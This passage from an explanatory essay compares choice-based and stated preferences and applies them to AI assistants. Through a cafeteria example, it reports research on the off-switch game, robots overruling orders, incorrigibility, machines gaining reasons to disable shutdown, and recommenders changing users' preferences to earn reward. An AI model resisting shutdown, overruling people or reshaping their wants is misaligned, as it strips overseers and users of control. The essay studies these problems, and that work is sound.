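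An observer also has to interpret what Daniel says. He may have eaten cake at every lunch last year, in which case taking it 80 percent of the time means he is eating less sugar. Or he may mean that he would like to eat less if he lost nothing by it, and still think the cake is worth it. The observer should ask him about this before deciding that his behavior contradicts what he said.

### An experiment with lotteries

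Whether to rely on people's choices or their statements has become a more practical question as people delegate decisions to AI agents. A traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover because she didn't think to rule those out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether such an agent does better with a person's instructions or a record of her past choices.

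The analysis covered 267 American adults recruited online and excluded others whose instructions were useless or seemed to contain pasted text. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Some pairs were easy, such as those where one lottery was plainly better. The rest were harder or came from sets that often lead people to choose inconsistently. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote.

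Participants then made their own choices in 13 new pairs of lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's earlier choices or her instructions, and counted how often it picked the same lottery she did. Participants could earn a bonus from a lottery that they or one of the agents had chosen, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write clear instructions.

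| What the predictor had | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude with her written instructions | 71% |
| Claude with instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and instructions was statistically clear, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with how much each one improved Claude's predictions. Claude matched 65 percent of a person's answers without knowing anything about her. Her instructions added six points to that figure, and her choices added nine. The economic model, which estimated how much risk she would accept and allowed for some randomness in her choices, did about as well as Claude with the same data.

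Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if the choices came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tend to produce inconsistency. Two easy choices raised the figure only to 68 percent, presumably because nearly everyone makes the same ones.

People seem to have had trouble putting into words what they were doing. Language itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because the instructions that Claude wrote worked nearly as well as the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. Participants often used words like "highest" and "chance," while Claude more often wrote about "expected value." Ellis and Huang got similar results when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the predictions, although the two models differed in how they handled conflicts between instructions and past choices.

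Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. When participants were asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Choices worked better on average even for the people who trusted their instructions more.

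### Later choices as the criterion

Ellis and Huang scored both agents against what participants later chose. That criterion settles in advance any dispute about whether choices or statements better reflect what people want. Past choices have an advantage at predicting future choices of the same kind because whatever influenced the earlier choices, including any mistakes, will probably influence the later ones.

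The same test would give a far too confident answer about Daniel. An agent that saw his past lunches and always picked cake would match 80 percent of his later choices. An agent that followed his wish to eat less sugar and always picked fruit would match 20 percent. By this measure, he communicates his preferences far better by eating than by speaking, even if he regrets most of the cake. If researchers instead asked him each evening which dessert he was glad to have had, the second agent might score much higher than the first.

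The criterion is more defensible for lotteries, because nobody in the experiment had to resist a craving and the participants had money at stake. Ellis and Huang also didn't tell participants that their new choices would be used as a benchmark, so they had little reason to imitate their own instructions. The result is good evidence that people leave out a lot when they describe how they choose. It is weaker evidence about how well an agent would do in an unfamiliar situation, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. In an unfamiliar situation, a stated principle might be more useful than old examples.

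Even with lotteries, it is not always clear that a later choice is right. Many people choose a certain prize over an 80 percent chance of a larger one. But many of the same people choose the larger prize when they have a 25 percent chance of the smaller prize or a 20 percent chance of the larger. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, they shouldn't switch, because both chances shrank in the same proportion, to a quarter of what they were.

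Choices had no significant advantage over instructions for participants who showed no such reversals in the first part of the experiment. The advantage was about six points greater for those who showed the maximum of four than for those who showed none. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who showed more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of them may also have written down a rule they believed in and then failed to follow it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of a similar puzzle, in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An agent that copied the reversals of a participant like that would score well, even though she might call them mistakes.

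Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what the person says differs from what they choose, for example because they are impatient or want to look good. People most need to know whether to believe the statement or the choice in these cases.

### Feeds that people use and feeds that they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. This treats her behavior as a sign of what she wants to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this method with asking people what they want to see.

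In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by that behavioral measure they preferred it. In Milli and colleagues' survey, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets in the feed of most recent tweets. They rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the recent feed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side.

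The researchers then re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user had said about them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility toward the user's own side, but about as much toward the other. Ranking by stated preferences therefore may not be best for political debate, even if it gives people something closer to what they asked for. The small pool of tweets may partly explain the result, since Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might have found polite ones from the other side.

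This study also uses a criterion that favors one answer. A feed sorted by people's stated preferences will satisfy those preferences, just as an agent given past choices will tend to match later ones. But the study does show that the two criteria can give different results for the same tweets, so a company can't assume that more use means more satisfaction.

Different kinds of behavior can also point to different values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. An AI model then rated which of these values each post in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts that users chose to follow tended to express values the users said they held, with an average correlation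 of 0.30. Among those posts, the values that the ranking program promoted had a slight negative correlation with the users' stated values, at −0.15.

People's choices of whom to follow mostly agree with their stated values. Likes and reposts also fitted those values fairly well, but replies did not, with an average correlation of −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People may reply to a post because it offends them, though this explanation needs more testing because replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement. If it is right, much of the conflict between what users say and what they do comes from treating an angry reply as a request for more such posts. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

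### The potato chip problem

Measuring engagement more carefully may not show a company what its users want, even if the company cares only about their welfare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

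In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. As long as her reflective side is interested, each post gives her an average benefit of v, at the cost of W, the value of what she could have done with the time. After each post there is a chance q that she still wants to continue. Once she has had enough, she leaves, unless the latest post hooks her impulsive side, which happens with probability p and carries her on to the next one. Then:

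expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

expected length of visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and nothing hooks her, so p is zero. She reads five posts on average and gains 2.5. The company then tries two changes:

| Version of the feed | q | p | Posts read | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
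| Posts that are harder to stop reading | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from five posts to seven. One makes her better off and the other takes away most of what she gained from the site, but a company that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making posts harder to stop reading, visits will grow to seven and a half posts, at which point she gains nothing. If it goes any further, she will delete her account, and the company's figures will have improved steadily until then.

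Her decision to leave is informative because she makes it away from the feed, when no post is tempting her. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could also learn a good deal about what its users value from small amounts of other data.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this openly, and it is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. The assumption suits most people who scroll until two in the morning, but the reflective side can be mistaken. A woman recovering from anorexia may sincerely say she wants to eat less and regard every meal as a lapse, but her friends should be glad that she ate.

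### Values as reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers should stop treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another. People usually form their preferences from reasons, which involve richer ideas such as health, honesty or beauty. On this view, learning someone's values means learning which reasons she accepts and how she applies them.

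They describe a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each thing she cares about, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then acts. Daniel might judge the fruit better for his health and the cake better for its taste, and also want to share dessert with his colleagues. His choice shows only the result of these steps, so two people can both take the cake even if one doesn't care about health and the other cares a great deal but had a colleague's birthday to celebrate.

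Reasons are most useful in situations that haven't come up before. Suppose the cafeteria introduces a sugar-free cake. A hundred choices between ordinary cake and fruit give little idea whether Daniel would want it. He might welcome it if he is avoiding sugar because diabetes runs in his family, but it wouldn't help if he is trying to stop snacking out of boredom. An assistant that had inferred a reason could guess whether he'd want the cake, and Daniel could correct the reason if it was wrong.

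People also can't always weigh their reasons on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not think they are equally good. A program that has to give each option a number will record a preference she doesn't have, and her eventual choice will appear to confirm it.

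Beck describes a recent defense of revealed preference by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma points out that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that a theory based on them doesn't depend on disputed claims about people's minds. She also doubts that people form detailed preferences before they act. Someone who drinks coffee on most days and tea before an important meeting need never think, "I prefer coffee on days without meetings." She can simply choose coffee, even though she would have chosen tea if she'd had a meeting in mind.

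Beck answers that we can treat preferences as mental states without knowing how the brain produces them, as long as they play the right part in causing choices. That removes much of the advantage of talking only about behavior. Thoma's doubt about detailed preferences is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that people asked for their reasons may make some up. Participants in Johansson and colleagues' experiment fluently explained choices they hadn't made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reasons may not always cause actions, but think reasons can still justify them. Daniel may be wrong about why he took the cake on Tuesday and still be right that his family history is a good reason to take the fruit on Wednesday.

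The behavioral side has a stronger argument when it says that endorsing a reason requires no sacrifice. Daniel can praise health for years without giving up a single slice of cake. But this is a reason to look for choices that better reveal what he values, not to ignore what he says. The cafeteria could let him lock in a week of fruit every Monday, in private and at no cost. If he accepts, the cafeteria would be wrong to keep serving him cake because he used to take it. If he declines every week and has no other objection to the offer, he probably values the cake more than he admits.

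## When an AI system's estimate conflicts with what a person asks for

Daniel's cafeteria only had to decide which dessert to put in front of him. Suppose he now has an AI assistant that orders his lunch. From his past choices and remarks, it estimates that he would be better off with fruit all next week, but he has asked for cake. The assistant could follow the request, act on its estimate or check with him first. Researchers have mostly studied this problem by asking a simpler question, whether a machine built to help someone has any reason to let that person switch it off.

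### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act before anyone can stop it. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

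For Daniel's assistant, the action is ordering a week of fruit. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that the order would make him better off by 2 and a 30 percent chance that it would make him worse off by 1:

acting at once = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1

letting him decide, if he never errs = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never loses by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, because that person stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. They also proved that the machine gains by waiting whenever its estimate leaves open that the action could help or harm. Nobody has to program the machine to obey, but it does have to treat the person's decision as evidence about what is good for them. If its model treated use of the off switch as random, it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

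People also make mistakes. If Daniel gives the wrong answer at a rate of e, whether or not the fruit would be good for him, then:

letting him decide = 0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 1 × e = 1.4 − 1.7e

This falls below 1.1 once e exceeds about 18 percent because, by Bayes' rule, a "no" from Daniel at that error rate lowers the chance that the fruit would be good for him from 70 to 33 percent, where the possible gain and loss balance. If he erred 30 percent of the time, his "no" would leave the chance at 50 percent, and the assistant would do better by its own estimates to order the fruit whatever he said.

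The value of letting Daniel decide also depends on which mistakes he makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when little is at stake. If Daniel let through 27 percent of the bad orders but blocked only 12 percent of the good ones, letting him decide would still be worth 1.15, because blocking a good order is the worse mistake and he would make it less often.

The machine's confidence matters at least as much as the person's error rate:

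| Chance that the action is good, by the machine's estimate | Acting at once | Letting a person who never errs decide | Error rate above which the machine does better to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 70% | 1.10 | 1.40 | 18% |
| 95% | 1.85 | 1.90 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |

If the machine is 99 percent sure of its estimate, it gains nothing by listening to a person who is wrong once in a hundred decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the game, similarly concludes that when the person sometimes errs, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

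Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more but was less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. For example, an assistant that knew nothing about Daniel would have to ask him about every item on the menu.

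### When overruling helps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the passenger can't judge how well it is driving.

Three of the same researchers extended the argument to robots that receive many orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of that person can do better than one that follows every order. The robot can use all the earlier orders to recognize a mistake. If Daniel has avoided nuts for a year and then taps "walnut cake," his assistant has good reason to suspect that he meant to tap the item above it.

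In the simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It eventually gained the most from using its own estimates when the person made the most mistakes, but it also learned more slowly in those cases, because careless orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

The proof depends on the robot having the right model. Researchers can check this in a simulation because they wrote down the person's preferences themselves. Nobody has such a record of Daniel's preferences, so nobody can check in the same way whether an assistant that overrules him has improved on his order.

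### When the machine has the wrong model

Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose models left out something the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding things the person didn't care about to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

Suppose the assistant's model includes only taste, sugar and price. Daniel orders a dry, sugary, expensive muffin because the cafeteria gives the profit to a children's hospital. No weighting of those three factors would make that muffin his best choice, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake. Daniel has private information that the model cannot represent. The fewer considerations a model includes, the more often it will classify a sensible order as a mistake.

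As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether its model could explain each one separately. If the model often couldn't, the robot kept obeying. This helped when the model was missing something and did no harm in the long run when it wasn't. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

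Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a safeguard against some kinds of error leaves a machine impossible to correct when it has another kind. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty machine therefore takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.

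The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average value by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so people would do better not to use the machine at all. An off switch that the machine can ignore changes nothing, because the machine's faulty scoring counts switching off as a loss of 54.

If the designers instead make shutdown automatic, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the machine does something else. That yields 1 from each of the nine working machines and nothing from the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But this protection fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down can make it shut itself down even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown may also fail, because even a tiny benefit would then be enough reason to avoid the switch.

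Carey mainly argues that people most need an off switch when the rest of the design has failed. Whether a machine defers shouldn't depend on the model that may be wrong. The off-switch theorem holds, but its assumptions exclude the cases in which someone would most want to use the switch. *Human Control* (2023) later set out conditions under which a machine that learns values does accept shutdown. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine knows what the person has observed. Few people could meet the first, and a machine that met the second would have no private information left to learn from the person.

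### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, a machine that defers to a person because it is uncertain may defer less as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a form of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn what it should do only from the person's decision. If it has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

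The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI doesn't know the color, so its makers argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know the answer. It asks them, they say red, and it then has no reason to let them switch it off.

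The AI was uncertain only about a detail. Similarly, Daniel's assistant might assume that he wants to live as long as possible and be unsure only about which diet would achieve that. When he says "stop," it can ask whether he prefers pears or plums and then carry on, because its model doesn't allow for his actual objection, which was to the goal.

Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch researchers and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied that the example gives the AI an absurd starting point, because a sensible design would never assign zero probability to what people really want. He argued that an AI that still had something to learn would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also thought an AI whose idea of human values was only 0.1 percent off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

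Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects further answers to be too little use to justify asking. This can happen long before it is certain. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. He also doubts that anyone can yet write a rule for learning values that would bring an AI close to the right ones. If someone could, the AI might be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

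According to the blog post, the disagreement is ultimately about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason to think it could, because an AI can't identify a person's values from any amount of behavior without further assumptions, and more data won't fix a bad assumption. A broad starting point makes this less likely, as Russell says, but designers who are unsure whether theirs is broad enough have the problem Carey described, and they can't rely on the machine's uncertainty to solve it.

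### Deference as a right

In the off-switch game, Daniel's "no" matters only as information, so an assistant that already knew what was best for him would have no reason to seek his permission. Yet most people would say that he is entitled to choose his own lunch even if he chooses badly. The assistant would commit Estlund's expert/boss fallacy if it inferred from the quality of its estimate that it may overrule him.

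One way to include this entitlement is to count overruling him as a harm in itself. If acting without his agreement counted as a harm of 1, then acting at once would be worth 0.1, and the assistant would gain from overruling him only if he erred more than 76 percent of the time. But this gives his right to decide a fixed weight, which can become trivial when the stakes are high. If the possible gain and loss were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 24 percent, and the assistant would be quickest to overrule him about the decisions that matter most to him, such as whether to have surgery.

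*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks deference above the machine's other goals. The machine compares actions by how well they respect human control, and considers other benefits only if the actions are equal on that measure. No expected benefit can then outweigh an instruction to stop, however confident the machine is. Deference therefore depends less on the machine's model of what people value, though the machine still has to recognize an instruction and determine whose instructions to follow.

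One objection to obedient machines is that they will carry out foolish orders. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* accepts this and shows that a machine could be responsive to human control or beneficial, either without the other. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restricts the requirement to obey to specified circumstances, since different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different situations.

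The same approach works for everyday requests if the circumstances depend on whose decision it is. Daniel has authority over his own lunch but not over what his colleagues eat, and the toddler in the car doesn't yet have the capacity to decide how to get to preschool. The law's presumption that adults have capacity also helps, because it prevents the assistant from treating every choice it disagrees with as evidence that Daniel can't choose.

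The assistant can respect Daniel's decision and still remind him that he said on Monday he wanted less sugar, then ask whether he still wants the cake. If he says yes, it should order the cake. Asking again before every lunch would also overrule him, by wearing him down.

### Deciding in advance

People can also give an assistant some of their authority. Daniel might tell the assistant to choose his lunch without consulting him as long as it costs less than €12. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes arrangements like this, in which a user sorts tasks into tiers by how sensitive the data are, how serious the consequences would be or whether they are reversible. The agent acts alone in some tiers and asks first in others. If the user isn't available, the agent postpones the decision or refuses the task.

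By default, such an agent wouldn't start a task on someone's behalf, but existing products don't always follow that rule. When someone opens an interactive session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the default is now for a classifier to approve the agent's actions instead of asking the user. A default can't count as the user's own decision if they can't find out what it is, and an audit in the same study found that companies document the default state of only 40 percent of the settings and actions it covered. For opt-outs that people have to request from the company, the figure was 19 percent.

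*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what someone says they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Part of this question has a fairly good answer when it concerns only a person's own affairs. If Daniel has told the assistant to refuse him cake at lunchtime, it can refuse, because it is enforcing his decision. If it has only inferred that such a rule would benefit him, it can suggest the rule and wait for him to agree.

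He should still be able to change his mind. When he sets up the rule, he could choose a one-day delay on cancelling it, so that he can't drop it because of a craving at noon but can end it by the next day if he has thought it over. He should choose the delay himself, because an assistant that set it could keep him to a rule he had given up.

### What current models do

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is one of the few to measure how AI models handle this conflict. An agent shown only a participant's past choices and one shown only her written instructions predicted different answers in 25 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 percent with GPT-5.4. When Ellis and Huang gave the same model both kinds of information, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of those cases and GPT in 49 percent.

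Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever the predictions conflicted, exactly one was right. Predictions from past choices were three percentage points more accurate overall, so for Claude they must have been right in about 56 percent of the conflicts. Claude's preference for the written instructions probably made it slightly less accurate. But participants had written those instructions for an agent to follow, and an agent isn't really following them if it drops them whenever it sees slightly better evidence.

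Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from training. Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution, which they say gives priority to users' stated goals, while OpenAI's training relies on people's ratings of answers. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and the two models differ in many other ways. The experiment also involved choices between lotteries, not direct orders. A model that discounts a general description of someone's tastes might still follow that person's specific request exactly.

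### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too loosely, and to consider the goals behind them and any standards the person hasn't mentioned. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about how someone wants a task done, but should generally do it their way. Under this approach, if Daniel asks for cake, an assistant could infer that he also wants a fork, but should not infer that he doesn't want the cake.

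OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The revision also adds defaults on supporting people's ability to choose and act for themselves.

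An AI system that uses more context can reveal things a person meant to keep private. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in the Spec. A user who has mentioned her pregnancy in one conversation asks ChatGPT in another to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message, even though it may help explain why she wants a different restaurant.

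That case is easy, because hardly anyone would want the message to mention the pregnancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples for having answers so obvious that they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. A harder example would be a user who has said for months that she wants to stop drinking and now asks for help choosing a wine. Mowshowitz considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

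OpenAI and Anthropic both base their models' obedience on more than uncertainty about what people want. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it wants its models to follow a chain of command, which settles whether OpenAI's, a developer's or a user's instructions take priority, rather than pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. If they pursued that goal, OpenAI argued, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" by deciding which instructions its models obey. Anthropic gives Claude more room for its own values, but asks it to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, even if it doesn't accept Anthropic's reasons.

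These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it, and OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Finding out what the models actually do requires examining their replies. The categories that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses for real conversations include replies that return the decision to the user, such as "This is ultimately your decision to make." A count of such sentences would be weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot can add one to the end of a very one-sided answer.

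### Systems that change what people want

In the off-switch game, the person's preferences stay the same while the machine learns them. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems also help form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. For example, a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan.

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts 60 percent of Daniel's desserts. It then lists cake first every day, and after three months he takes cake 95 percent of the time. By always predicting cake, the assistant is now right 95 percent of the time, because Daniel has become easier to predict, not because it understands him better. If its developers reward it for accurate predictions or satisfied users, it can earn the same reward by changing Daniel as by understanding him, and changing him may be easier.

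Influence isn't always bad, and a system that arranges people's options can hardly avoid it, because some option has to come first. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health campaigns deliberately try to change people's desire to smoke. They also describe an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between particular members of a network, and cooperation rose across the whole network.

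Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A system that learns mainly from clicks gets most of its evidence from the first layer, so it could strengthen a want that conflicts with the other three while its measured performance improves. They propose that developers aim for changes in preferences that people endorse on reflection, that are based on sound information, and that don't result from manipulation.

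A person's approval of a change is hard to use as a test, because the system may have influenced the approval too. After three months of cake, Daniel may sincerely say that he is glad he stopped worrying about sugar. It would help to ask him beforehand as well. If he would have objected in January to the change he approves of in April, someone should look at how it came about. The change may still be good, since people who come to love poetry often couldn't have predicted that they would.

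The company could also give a random group of users an ordinary menu and compare how the two groups' choices and stated goals change over several months. That would show how much the assistant is influencing people but not whether they welcome it, so the company would have to tell users what it had found and let them turn off the personalized menu.

### Profiles that people can correct

Daniel can't correct a profile that he has never seen. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), researchers asked people about inferences that chatbots had drawn about them. Participants wanted, among other things, to be able to withdraw or revise the wrong ones, and one wanted simply to reply, "chat, you're wrong."

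Correcting inferences doesn't remove all the discomfort, because participants were uncomfortable with very accurate inferences as well as very inaccurate ones. If a chatbot correctly guesses that a woman's marriage is failing, she has nothing to correct, but she may want to delete the guess or restrict who can use it. Participants were moderately comfortable with the AI company having access to inferences (3.75 on a five-point scale) and less comfortable with advertisers or other outside companies using them.

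*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring people's motivations from what they do, notes that people can feel uncomfortable being "perceived" by an AI, especially when its insights seem critical of them. It also warns that AI systems often state subjective judgments in an authoritative tone. It suggests letting users edit the system's proposed actions or start with their own idea for the system to refine.

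A system that lets people edit their profiles still has to do something sensible with the edits. If it treats Daniel's correction as one more piece of data, a few more slices of cake will outweigh it. The right response depends on what kind of entry he has changed:

| Entry in Daniel's profile | His edit | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Usually chooses cake" | "Half of those were for a colleague" | Keep the record of orders, but revise the estimate of what he eats |
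| "Values taste over health" | "I want to eat less sugar" | Use his statement when acting for him |
| "Probably has diabetes" | "I don't" | Stop acting on the guess, and don't pass it on |
| "Responds well to discounts" | "Don't use this" | Stop using it, even if it is true |

For the second entry, the assistant can record its prediction and Daniel's stated goal separately. It may continue to predict that he will take cake on four days out of five, which helps the kitchen decide how much to bake, but his goal should guide its recommendations. Others who have an independent reason to check a fact needn't accept a person's edits. For example, a website has such a reason when a fifteen-year-old changes her age to twenty.

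Showing people their profiles can also influence them. The borrowers in Bauer and Gill's study moved toward the predictions they saw, and Daniel might come to think of himself as someone who doesn't care about his health because his assistant classified him that way. It is better to ask him to describe himself before showing him the profile. The assistant should also show the evidence for each entry, which would make the entry easier for him to dispute. If "values taste over health" came with "chose cake on 16 of the last 20 days," he might remember that it was a month of birthdays.

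People's goals change too, so an edit from last year may no longer be right. If Daniel has taken cake every day for a month since saying he wanted less sugar, the assistant can ask him whether he still has that goal, but it shouldn't delete the goal for him.
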